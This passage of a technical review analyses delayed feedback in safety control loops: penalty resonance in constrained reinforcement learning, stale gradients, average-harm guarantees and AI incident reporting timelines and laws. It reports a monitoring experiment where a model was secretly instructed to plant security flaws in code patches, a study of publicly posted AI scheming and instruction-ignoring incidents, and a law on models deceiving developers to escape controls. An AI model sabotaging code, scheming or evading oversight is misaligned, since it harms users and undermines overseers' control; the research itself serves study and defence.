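Here c_p is the critic's figure, which steers the policy, and c_m is the response in the measured cost. As before, θ and λ are distances from the balance point. The quantity E = αθ² + ηλ² serves as the energy of the swing, and it changes at the rate

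E′ = −2αηaθ² + 2αη(c_m − c_p)θλ

The first term is friction, which only ever removes energy. If c_p and c_m are equal, the second term vanishes and the swing can't grow. This holds even if both figures are wrong or vary widely, as long as they are wrong in the same way and stay positive. (When the software updates in steps, it also needs a small enough penalty step.)

If they differ, the second term can add energy. The policy and the penalty peak a quarter of a cycle apart, so their product θλ alternates in sign at twice the frequency of the oscillation. If the difference also alternates at twice the oscillation's frequency, it can match the sign of θλ and add energy throughout the cycle. This is called *parametric resonance*, and a child uses it to pump a swing by standing up and squatting down twice in each full swing.

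Let ε be the size of the disagreement as a fraction of the average response c. The swing's natural frequency is ω₀ = c√(αη). Averaged over a cycle, friction removes energy at a relative rate of ηa, and a disagreement with the right timing adds it at ω₀ε/2. The swing therefore grows if

ε > (2a/c) √(η/α)

The tolerance shrinks with the square root of α/η, the ratio of the penalty's step size to the policy's. When a and c both equal 1 and the ratio is 100, the formula gives a tolerance of 20 percent, and Baelde's more exact version gives 18 percent. The table converts Baelde's calculated growth rates at that ratio into halving and doubling times.

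| Variation in the critic's figure | Variation in the measured response | Effect on a swing |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Halves every 1,500 steps |
| None | 15% | Halves every 9,200 steps |
| None | 20% | Doubles every 13,900 steps |
| 20% | 50% | Doubles every 2,300 steps |
| 90% | 90% | Halves every 3,100 steps |

A critic can make the swing grow without being very out of date. Suppose it follows the true response like an exponential average with time constant T, and the true response varies by 30 percent over a resonant cycle of 314 steps. By Baelde's formula for a lagging critic, the swing grows once T exceeds about 38 steps, or an eighth of the cycle.

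Variation in the level of the cost is less dangerous than variation in how the cost responds to the policy, because it can't make a swing grow without limit. It can still force a large one, though. At a ratio of 100 and the worst frequency, the penalty swung about 110 times as far as it needed to for following a slow change.

### Step sizes in public code

Convergence proofs usually assume that the penalty has a smaller step size than the policy, but Baelde found the opposite in the default settings of three public codebases in August 2026. The penalty's step size was 167 times the policy's in OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents and 117 times in OmniSafe and Safe Policy Optimization. All three use a learned critic to update the policy and raw measured cost to update the penalty.

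These ratios are upper bounds, because the software updates the penalty once per batch and the policy many times. With 40 policy steps per batch, a nominal ratio of 117 would act roughly like a ratio of 3, and the formula's tolerance would rise from 18 percent to more than 100 percent. The comparison also depends on a/c, which changes with the units of reward and cost. The defaults therefore show that the penalty is fairly fast, but not that any particular training run is close to resonance.

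With OmniSafe's step sizes and c near 1, the resonant cycle would last about 970 updates. If each update takes one to ten minutes, that is between 16 hours and a week, a range that includes the daily cycle of many online services.

### Tests on a learning agent

Baelde tested the theory on a simple task in which an agent repeatedly chooses a number between 0 and 1. Higher numbers earn more reward but also cost more, and the cost per unit rises and falls in a cycle that the agent can't observe. The agent's critic learned from the latest 5,000 interactions. These covered about 20 cycles at the main test frequency, so the critic learned only the average response. The penalty responded to the average cost over the last ten steps.

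A run counted as locked if the penalty swung strongly at half the frequency of the environment's cycle, the signature of this resonance. At an effective ratio of 58, the theory predicted locking once the variation exceeded 19 percent. One of ten runs locked at 15 percent variation, four at 20 percent and all ten at 30 percent. Even the ten-step average roughly halved the loop's damping.

Runs locked more often at higher ratios, as predicted. With 40 percent variation, all ten runs with a ratio of 100 locked, and none with a ratio of 10 did. With 80 percent variation, nine of ten runs with a ratio of 10 locked at the one frequency where the theory predicted locking, and none of the 50 runs with a ratio of 1 locked.

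Baelde also tried two modified agents. One had a PID penalty with only a proportional term added. The other had a critic that received the current phase of the cycle, so its estimate varied with the measured response. The table compares them at a ratio of 100 with 40 percent variation. The runs cover five frequencies, and the other columns are for the frequency closest to resonance.

| Agent | Locked runs | Reward | Average cost relative to limit |
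|---|---|---|---|
| Plain penalty | 29 of 50 | 0.227 | −0.022 |
| PID penalty | 2 of 50 | 0.232 | −0.018 |
| Critic that knows the phase | 0 of 25 | 0.238 | −0.007 |

Without any variation, the plain agent earned 0.248, so it lost about 8 percent of its reward at resonance. Its average cost stayed below the limit, and a developer who monitored only that average would have seen nothing wrong. The averages cover 10,000 steps, so the cost could still have exceeded the limit for short periods. The agent whose critic had access to the phase lost about half as much reward, so locking explains only part of the loss. Much of the rest probably comes from the forced swing, which remains when the two signals agree.

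The PID result contradicted the linear prediction. The proportional term doubled the tolerance to 30 percent, which should not have been enough at 40 percent variation. Baelde had predicted that at least six of ten runs near resonance would lock, but none did. The proposed explanation is that the varying response also makes the measured cost rise and fall, which forces the penalty to swing. In the linear model, the penalty swings by up to 0.77 on either side of an average of 0.70, but the actual penalty can't fall below zero. This floor cuts off the bottom of the swing, which mostly prevents locking in the PID agent.

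That seems right but incomplete. In a follow-up near resonance with 30 and 35 percent variation, the linear model predicted that 16 of 20 runs would lock and a simulation that included the floor predicted nine, but only two did. The floor also doesn't always help, since the plain agent locked at several frequencies where the linear theory predicted it would be stable.

Baelde mainly recommends driving both updates from the same cost estimate, most simply by feeding the critic's prediction to the penalty. The agent with the phase-aware critic does not quite test this, since its penalty still used measured cost and its critic had information that a developer may not have. If the critic drives both updates and underestimates the cost by a constant amount, the true cost settles above the limit by that amount, so the developer has to check the critic against measured harm and shift the target.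 If the critic is slow to reflect changes in the policy itself, its lag also enters the penalty's running total, where smoothing can destabilise the loop.

### Where the linear analysis stops

The formulas describe small movements around a balance point at which the penalty is above zero. They also reduce the policy to one number, which is exact only in special cases, but a neural network has millions of parameters or more. Baelde expects the mechanism to also occur in larger policies but has not shown this. The test agent used plain gradient steps, whereas much training software uses optimisers such as Adam that rescale each step.

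The threshold also assumes that the disagreement follows a regular cycle. When the disagreement is irregular and spread over many frequencies, only part of it falls near resonance, so the loop tolerates more of it. In Baelde's calculations, spreading the disagreement over a band 32 times as wide as the loop's damping rate more than tripled the tolerance. A training run on randomly drawn prompts is presumably closer to this case than to a regular cycle.

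An earlier result from Stooke and colleagues doesn't obviously fit, because cost swings shrank as they raised the integral gain, which also raises the step-size ratio. Baelde suggests that the higher gain moved the loop's natural frequency away from the frequencies at which the improving policy disturbed it. If so, the swings should be largest at some intermediate gain, but Baelde has not tested this.

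### A policy that uses the previous penalty

The penalty itself can also be out of date. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, analyse training in which each new policy learns under a penalty calculated from the previous policy's data. They also drop the running total and calculate the penalty afresh from each batch:

λ = β(C + C_w − d)

C is the average cost, d is the limit, and C_w is a second average that gives more weight to episodes with a high reward after the penalty. The software keeps λ between zero and a maximum. Since C_w depends on λ, the software finds λ by a short numerical search. If every episode costs the same, the penalty starts when the cost passes half the limit.

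Their theorem multiplies two sensitivities, how strongly the policy responds to the penalty and how strongly the penalty responds to the policy. Call the product q. If the policy trains fully under each penalty, its distance e from the balance point satisfies

e(t+1) ≤ q e(t−1)

so the loop converges whenever q is below 1. Chatbot filters that staff set afresh each week settled for the same reason, whatever the delay, as long as the gain was below 1. Nothing in the proof seems to depend on the penalty being only one step old, so longer fixed delays should slow convergence without preventing it.

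Dropping the running total can again cause a lasting error. A smaller β lowers q but also weakens the penalty, which loosens the guaranteed bound on the remaining excess harm. To meet the limit exactly with the best possible reward, the developer would have to calculate β from the correct penalty, the unknown that the method is supposed to find.

The proof covers only tabular policies, which list a separate probability for every action in every situation, and it requires a bonus for random behaviour. The guaranteed range of β also shrinks exponentially with the largest possible total reward, so it is probably too narrow to use for realistic tasks.

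Yu and colleagues' experiments with neural networks are more encouraging, though they didn't vary the delay. On a simulated four-legged robot, the share of training updates with cost above the limit fell from 38.7 percent with the plain penalty to 6.7 percent, and on a two-legged one it fell from 41.7 to 13.0 percent. The penalty changed about ten times as much per update, so large changes in the penalty don't necessarily mean poor control. Starting before cost reaches the limit seems to explain part of the gain. On the four-legged robot, a simpler variant exceeded the limit in 52.9 percent of updates when it started at the limit, and in 24.8 percent when it started at half the limit.

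The method doesn't remove the mismatch that Baelde describes. In one of its two versions, the critics learn from a store of older data while the penalty comes from recent episodes.

### Gradients from an older policy

Asynchronous training creates another age gap, because it updates the current model with gradients or outputs from an older copy. This problem arises with any training objective, and most research on it has used ordinary rewards and errors instead of safety costs. As the weekly chatbot rule implies, the more delayed the gradients are, the lower the learning rate must be. Giladi and colleagues also found that momentum lowers the highest stable learning rate further when gradients are delayed. They recommend either turning momentum off or delaying the momentum term by as much as the gradient. With the matching delay, more momentum makes training more stable.

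The evidence for language models comes from *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, which trained two Llama models with about 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Training stayed stable when the learning rate times the number of updates between refreshes of the copy of the model that generates training data was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Among the runs that collapsed, older data didn't make the collapse happen sooner. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, it happened after 32 updates whether the copy was refreshed every 8, 16 or 32 updates.

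*GAC* (2026) reports a different pattern for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training on fresh outputs stayed stable, but training collapsed at around step 220 with outputs 8 steps old, around step 150 with outputs 16 steps old, and around step 130 with outputs 32 steps old. The two studies used different models and set up the delay differently, so both results may be correct.

Some software can recalculate a late gradient for the current parameters before using it. The method in *IGT-OMD* (Amoh, Parker and Marrero, 2026) stores enough information to do this. On a linear control task, its highest stable learning rate stayed at 0.093 for delays of up to 100 rounds, while that of an uncorrected method fell to 0.010. On another task, the correction reduced losses with Adam and with a method designed for delayed feedback, but with plain gradient steps it made the losses from delay about four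 times as large.

Stale gradients and safety penalties could interact badly. If a developer divides the policy's learning rate by five to cope with old data but leaves the penalty's unchanged, the ratio of the penalty's step size to the policy's rises fivefold, for example from 117 to 585. In Baelde's formula, with a and c equal to 1, that increase lowers the tolerance for a regular mismatch from about 18 percent to about 8 percent. None of these studies tested the combination.

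### Language models with safety costs

Little work has tested language models with both a safety cost and stale data. The experiments by Baelde and by Yu and colleagues involve safety-style constraints but no language model, and the language-model experiments on stale data have no safety cost. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 70-million-parameter language model under a harm limit, but the policy and the penalty both used a cost model's scores for the same batch of sampled answers, so the scores could differ little in age. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* has no changing penalty that could lag behind the policy. However, its cost term switches on only when a batch's average cost exceeds the limit, which could itself cause swings if the switch used late data.

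Baelde's resonance may pose little risk to many language models. If a fixed cost model scores answers to a fixed set of prompts, the relation between policy and cost has no daily cycle. The risk is more plausible for a model that learns continually from live users, using a critic trained on stored conversations and a penalty based on today's harm count.

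## Guarantees on average harm when feedback is late

Several researchers have proved that an overseer with late information can still hold average harm to its limit. Like the loops described so far, their overseers base corrections on a running total of past excesses. The proofs set no maximum for the gain multiplied by the delay. Late and forceful correction still makes harm swing, but the average can meet its limit even when the swings are wide.

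### An overseer that adjusts its own caution

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose an oversight loop for AI agents. In each round, the agent lists several possible actions and rates the usefulness U of each. One of them is a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. A group of weaker models also scores every action. The penalty Δ for an action adds up how far each model's score for it differs from that model's score for the fallback. The software then carries out the action with the highest value of

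U − λΔ

and chooses the fallback if there is a tie. At λ = 0 the agent's own ratings decide, and at a high enough λ the fallback always wins.

The overseer then observes the action's loss, a number between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one. The update is

λ ← λ + K(loss − limit)

This is the safety penalty update from training, applied to a deployed system. With a limit of 5 percent and a gain K of 0.1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless actions cancel one harmful one.

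The guarantee requires that the fallback never causes harm and that at least one of the weaker models scores each of the other actions differently from the fallback. If the numbers of situations and actions are also finite, there is some value, λ_safe, at which the agent always takes the fallback. The guarantee still holds if the models barely distinguish harmful actions from the fallback, but λ_safe is higher.

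### Why the average holds

Because every round adds K(loss − limit), λ is a ledger of the total excess so far. After n rounds,

average loss = limit + (λ now − λ at the start) / (K × n)

The ledger can't rise far. At or above λ_safe every action is harmless, so λ falls, and from just below λ_safe one round can add at most K. If λ starts at λ₀, no higher than λ_safe + K, this gives

average loss ≤ limit + [(λ_safe − λ₀)/K + 1] / n

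The last term shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) used the same kind of argument for forecasts.

Now suppose reports arrive up to D rounds late. The overseer's λ includes only the reported losses, so imagine a second ledger that includes all of them. Look back to the last round in which λ was below λ_safe. Every action since then has been harmless. The second ledger can therefore exceed that λ only because of losses whose reports had not yet arrived, which come from that round and the D rounds before it. These are at most D + 1 losses of at most 1 each, so

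average loss ≤ limit + [(λ_safe − λ₀)/K + D + 1] / n

A delay of D rounds adds at most D harmful actions to the guaranteed maximum over the system's whole life. With λ_safe = 1, λ₀ = 0, K = 0.1 and a limit of 5 percent, a delay of 100 rounds raises the maximum average after 1,000 rounds from 6.1 to 16.1 percent. After 100,000 rounds, the same delay raises the maximum average only from 5.01 to 5.11 percent.

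The bound gets tighter as the gain K rises, but the loop needs a lower K to stay stable when the delay is long. An overseer who chose K from this formula alone could easily make harm oscillate.

### The same average with and without bursts

Overman and Bayati also analyse a minimal case with one situation and two actions, the fallback and a harmful action that the agent prefers whenever λ is below λ_safe. With a limit of 5 percent and immediate reports, the agent settles into a pattern of one harmful action followed by 19 harmless ones. If every report arrives nine rounds late, the average is still 5 percent, but the agent takes ten harmful actions in a row followed by 190 harmless ones.

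The second pattern is a limit cycle, like that of the overseer who could only switch a feature on or off. Whenever λ returns to the same value after each cycle, the average loss over the cycle equals the limit. Bounded losses and a safe fallback stop the swings from growing and keep the ledger bounded. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (Wang, Zhou and Dobriban, 2026) reports that late feedback can make its controller overshoot more, because several predictions go out before an update takes effect, but the long-run guarantee still holds.

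Bursts can also occur without any delay. The basic algorithm has no floor under λ, so 1,000 harmless rounds at K = 0.1 lower it by 5. The agent could then take about 53 harmful actions in a row before λ returned to its earlier value, and the average over the whole period would still be 5 percent. In their main coding experiment, Overman and Bayati gave λ the same floor at zero that safety penalties have in training. This stops harmless rounds from offsetting later harm by pushing λ below zero. The upper bound still holds because a floor can only make λ higher.

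Holding average harm very close to a target has a drawback, because the overseer has to respond to luck. A system with a steady 5 percent chance of harm in each round would cause about 500 harms in 10,000 rounds, but chance would typically move that total by about 22. To keep the total much closer to 500, the overseer has to tighten controls after bad luck and loosen them after good luck. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that this drawback begins when the permitted error in the average shrinks faster than one over the square root of the number of rounds. It disappears if the error has to be that small in only one direction, and for harm the upper limit is usually the one that matters.

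### Experiments with immediate feedback

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches of increasing thoroughness, and the quickest one was the fallback. With probability one half, the model also received a secret instruction to insert a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each scored the patches after seeing four random files from the project.

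| Setting | Patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Limit of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Limit of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Limit of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Limit of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The ledger forces the average towards the limit even if the weaker models judge badly, so the share of problems solved is a better measure of their judgement than the match with the limits. At a limit of 5 percent, the agent solved only 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than with the fallback alone, and about half as many as without oversight.

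The MACHIAVELLI benchmark labels unethical choices in text adventure games. In two of these games, limits of 5, 10 and 15 percent produced average violation rates between 6.1 and 12.7 percent, compared with 21.5 and 30 percent without oversight.

None of the experiments delayed the feedback, so only the proof supports the result for late reports. In a run of 300 problems, reports up to 30 problems late would add ten percentage points to the guaranteed maximum.

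Delay might have mattered most in a test where the share of sabotaged patches rose from 20 to 80 percent for the middle hundred problems. At a limit of 5 percent, the flaw rate in that stretch was 6.1 percent, compared with 18.2 percent for an adaptive majority vote. With reports 30 problems late, the overseer would have handled almost a third of the stretch before receiving the first report from it.

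### When a swing does more damage

Suppose two systems each take 100,000 actions a week under a 5 percent limit on the average rate of harm. One causes harm in 5 percent of its actions every week, and the other alternates weekly between 1 and 9 percent. Both cause 260,000 harmful actions a year. If every harmful action does the same damage regardless of when it happens, the second system is no worse than the first, even if the damage is permanent. In that case, though, a quiet week doesn't undo the harm done to people the week before.

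The alternating system is worse when harms that occur close together do more damage. Suppose staff can undo 6,000 harmful actions a week, such as wrongly deleted files, and whatever they don't undo that week becomes permanent. They can undo all of the steady system's harmful actions, but the alternating system leaves 3,000 permanent harms every other week, or 78,000 a year. If damage grows with the square of the harm rate, the alternating system does 64 percent more of it. If a harm rate above 8 percent would overwhelm an emergency service, only the alternating system would overwhelm it.

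A limit on average harm is a poor safeguard against harm that must not happen even once. Overman and Bayati say their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement checks on individual actions.

### What the assumptions contribute

Bounded delay limits how many harms can still be unreported when the overseer reaches a safe setting. If some reports take years, D may exceed the number of rounds so far, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

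Bounded loss limits how much each of those harms can count. The overseer can always rescale losses to lie between 0 and 1, but rescaling can make the guarantee useless. Suppose the worst possible harm is 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary one. If the worst harm counts as 1, an ordinary harm counts as 0.001, and a limit of 5 percent ordinary harms becomes a limit of 0.00005 on average loss. With a delay of 100 rounds, the delay term would take about two million rounds to shrink to that limit.

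The overseer also has to know the limit, because it subtracts the limit in every update. If the limit is "no more harm than last year's model", it is an estimate, and a constant error in that estimate shifts the average harm by the same amount.

The proof also assumes that every loss is eventually reported. If half of all harmful actions are never reported and the overseer treats unreported actions as harmless, holding reported harm to 5 percent allows a true rate of 10 percent, and waiting longer does not close the gap. Overman and Bayati find that biased measurements also leave a lasting gap, whereas the effect of random errors that average out to zero shrinks over time.

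Leaving out the missing cases doesn't solve the problem. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) extends its method to allow delays of up to D rounds and discards outcomes that arrive later, so its guarantee covers only the average over rounds with an observed outcome. If serious harms take longest to confirm, they are the most likely to be left out of that average.

### Correcting for lost feedback

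An overseer can correct for missing reports if it knows the chance of losing each one. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, study software that returns a set of possible answers and widens or narrows the set to keep the average loss at a chosen limit. When all the feedback arrives, but late, the delay again adds a term of order D/n to the bound. They then limit how many pending cases the software can follow at once.

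In one test, Wang and Simeone used software that outlines tumours in 2,151 medical images and is allowed to miss 10 percent of the tumour area on average. Simulated feedback arrived an average of 32 rounds late. When the software could follow only the latest case, it received almost no feedback and kept missing nearly all of the tumour area. Their method instead chooses at random which cases to follow and gives those results more weight. For example, if it follows one case in ten to the end, each result counts ten times. In an image classification test with delays of up to 100 rounds, following four cases at a time controlled the average error about as well as following all of them.

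This works because the software sets the odds of following a case. An overseer could also set the odds of a random audit, but doesn't know the odds that a user will report a harm. Even when the software followed every case, long delays made the tumour outlines larger and so less precise, because the software was using older information. The average still stayed near its limit.

### Guarantees that limit the swings too

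A different update rule can keep the average guarantee and avoid the swings caused by delay. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse forecasts whose outcomes arrive a fixed number of steps later. The rule starts each correction from the setting used for the forecast that has just been graded, instead of from the latest setting. This creates several separate loops that take turns, and each loop makes a new correction only after the effect of its last one has been measured.

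The chatbot company from the earlier example, whose measurements are two weeks old, could rotate three filter settings in this way. With K = 0.5, an excess of 10 would last for weeks 0 to 2, then fall to 5 for three weeks and to 2.5 for another three, without overshoot. The company would learn more slowly than under the original rule, because it would adjust each setting using only measurements from the weeks when that setting was in use.

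Another kind of guarantee adds up only the amounts by which a system exceeds its limit, so rounds under the limit cannot offset rounds over it. Yi, Li and colleagues (2021) use this measure in *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization*. The total is zero for the steady system above, while the alternating one adds four percentage points every other week.

*Dynamic Optimistic Constrained OCO with Memory via Delay Equivalence* (Abdullah, Elayoubi and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds on this total when feedback is late. If conditions don't change too fast, the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so harm can't keep swinging above the limit by the same amount forever. But delay loosens these bounds more than it loosens bounds on the average. In one version, a delay of D rounds multiplies the main term of the bound by (D + 1)^1.5, so a delay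 of three rounds makes that term eight times as large.

The proof also requires the constraints to be convex, meaning that a blend of two acceptable settings is always acceptable. It further requires that some sequence of choices would have met the limit in every round. A company could check convexity for a single filter dial, but probably not for a large language model with billions of adjustable weights.

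## Where the time goes between an AI incident and its correction

The guarantees on average harm assume that every report arrives within a known number of rounds. For a deployed AI system, that number is the sum of several waits. Someone has to notice the harm and report it to a party that can act. That party verifies the report, adds it to a count and decides what to do. Engineers then build and release a fix, which takes time to affect users. Published measurements cover only a few of these stages, and laws set deadlines for a few more.

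### Noticing the harm

Software detects some harm almost immediately. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes three layers of monitoring that AI providers use. Filters and fast classifiers check inputs and outputs while the model is answering, slower classifiers re-examine flagged conversations afterwards, and other monitors periodically review stored logs. A harm that only the log review can detect goes undetected until the next review.

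Automatic monitors also miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Software can presumably detect faults in a cloud service more easily than bad medical advice, so the share reported by people may well be higher for harmful answers. Adding monitors helps, but staff have to check the alerts each one produces, which moves part of the delay from noticing incidents to verifying them.

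Staff can also see a signal without understanding it, as OpenAI's engineers did for about two months in the case Rosenbacke and colleagues describe.

People outside the company sometimes notice incidents first. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 AI transcripts that users had posted on X. They found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system showed signs of scheming (secretly pursuing goals its users or developers didn't intend) or of related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the topic probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

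Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that public posts could reveal an incident within minutes, but they give no measured time between an incident and its detection. The method also depends on users recognising odd behaviour and wanting to post about it.

### Why many incidents go unreported

Companies have the best information about their own failures and a strong reason not to share it. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains that a written record of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar suits pending. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own data. Eight years after he began, they mostly have not. Companies do collect user complaints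 and bug reports, which can serve some of the same purposes without mentioning harm.

Other industries have had the same problem. Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed nine of them in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* and found that few reporting systems both help people learn from failures and hold someone responsible. A voluntary channel that leads straight to a regulator with the power to fine will deter the people who know most from reporting. US aviation has at least eight separate voluntary programmes for pilots, technicians and other groups. One study estimated that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Nobody has the data to make such an estimate for most AI harms.

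*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how large the gap between actual and recorded incidents might be. It estimates that when US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, chatbots encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A similar OECD collection had one for 2024 and three for 2025, after the researchers removed duplicates and entries that did not describe a specific case.

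The estimates in the millions are rough because they extend OpenAI's published figures to every chatbot. They also count bad answers, most of which probably don't lead to an injury that reaches the news. But the databases would mislead an overseer about the trend as well as the level. Matching entries rose sixfold in one and threefold in the other, while the estimated share of these conversations that went badly fell from about 60 to 33 percent. The total number that went badly still grew because three times as many people were having these conversations.

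Counting harms is also difficult because a single database entry can describe one death or a company's statement about thousands of users. Two broad entries of the second kind raised the number of harms that Mengesha and colleagues attributed to the 2025 entries from a handful to between 10,014 and 110,025. A harm signal based on that total would jump by a factor of thousands because of how an editor described two news stories.

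### How late the databases are

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the *reporting delay*, the time between an incident and its appearance in the data, for two kinds of incident in the AI Incident Database. For self-driving cars, the mean delay was 170 days. For deepfakes (fake images, audio or video of real people) since 2021, the median was one day.

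The difference is smaller than it looks, because the 170-day figure for self-driving cars is a mean and the one-day figure for deepfakes is a median. The curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the self-driving delays has a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports must account for much of the mean. The data also contain 565 news reports about only 75 incidents. If the calculation includes follow-up articles, as it seems to, the first news of a crash usually came much sooner than 170 days. The deepfake figure, in contrast, may be too low, because often nobody knows when a fake first did harm and editors may have to date the incident by its discovery.

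Neither figure seems to include the time editors need to add a news story to the database. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say this takes days, weeks or even months, but they don't give a distribution.

Self-driving cars allow a rare check on what news-based data miss. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12. Shifting the database's counts by two months to allow for late news raised it to only 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

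Abraham and colleagues conclude that late reporting is not the main cause of the mismatch. Journalists' choice of which crashes to cover probably matters more. But a single fixed time shift can't correct for delays that range from a day to years, so late reporting may contribute more than this test suggests.

News coverage can even make the signal move the wrong way. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, and the company stopped operating. Its collisions in the state's records fell to almost zero, but incidents in the database rose over the next six months because the story attracted so much coverage. The rise was within the range of chance, but an overseer who relied on the database could have tightened the rules for cars that were no longer on the road.

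The database also influences the news. In 2026, four days after the database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", *The Guardian* reported that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale. More coverage of this kind presumably gives the editors more stories to add.

Raw counts can also be slow to show a change that has already happened. Recorded deepfake incidents stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. After adjusting for media attention and the availability of deepfake tools, Abraham and colleagues place the turning point in March 2022. Their adjustment uses the popularity of software projects as a stand-in for how much people used the tools. They also had years of later data, while someone watching in 2022 would have had to recognise the change from a few months of sparse reports.

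### Legal deadlines start when someone finds out

Several laws and one voluntary code now limit how long a company may wait before reporting an incident. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the voluntary code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, covers the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, the largest and most advanced ones.

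| Rule | Longest permitted wait | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | The provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident |
| EU general-purpose code | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
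| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred |

In each case, the deadline runs from when someone learns of the harm, not from when it occurs. Suppose a hiring tool illegally rejects older applicants for a year before its provider finds out. A report 15 days later meets the EU deadline, although the first harm is by then 380 days old. These deadlines therefore don't limit how long harm goes unnoticed, which may be much longer than the time allowed for reporting. A company that monitors its system poorly learns of harm later and so can report it later, although other rules may require it to monitor.

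Article 73 reduces the time lost to verification. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, so the 15-day deadline is an outer limit. It may also send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The general-purpose code also calls for updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

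Once the report arrives, the national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. If everyone uses all the time allowed, 22 days can pass between awareness of the incident and the authority's first response. That is about as long as the three-week delay in the earlier example of spreading harm. If the authority were the only one correcting the system, harm that doubled in less than about seven weeks would leave too little margin, even if someone noticed the harm the day it began.

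In practice the provider can act sooner. Article 73 requires it to investigate without delay and take corrective action. But until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system during the investigation in a way that could hide the causes, so it has good reason to send the first report quickly.

Correction takes longer when there is a dispute. When an authority finds that a system breaks the Act, it can give the company up to 15 working days to fix the system, but the relevant article sets no deadline for the evaluation before that finding.

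Most of these laws also leave out ordinary harm. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. California's law mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Sidhu and colleagues point out that it also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to escape their controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. New York's final version adopts California's definition. A chatbot that gave 30 harmful answers per 100,000 instead of 20 would probably trigger none of these duties, so its developer's own count would remain the only signal of harm.

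### What applies after the EU's 2026 amendment

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks them in the full text. The amendments neither changed the deadlines in Article 73 nor postponed the article, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives the same date.

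But the amendment did postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Since Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, it probably binds few providers, if any, until then. Before the final vote, the law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the duties for high-risk systems and expected the rules on those systems to be delayed. Even after the rules apply, systems already on the market will generally stay exempt until their designs change significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

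The most important EU reporting duty today applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most powerful models. They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to the provision quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law sets no number of days, so the code's deadlines are useful. The duty dates from August 2025, and Reed Smith, another law firm, notes that formal enforcement began a year later. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

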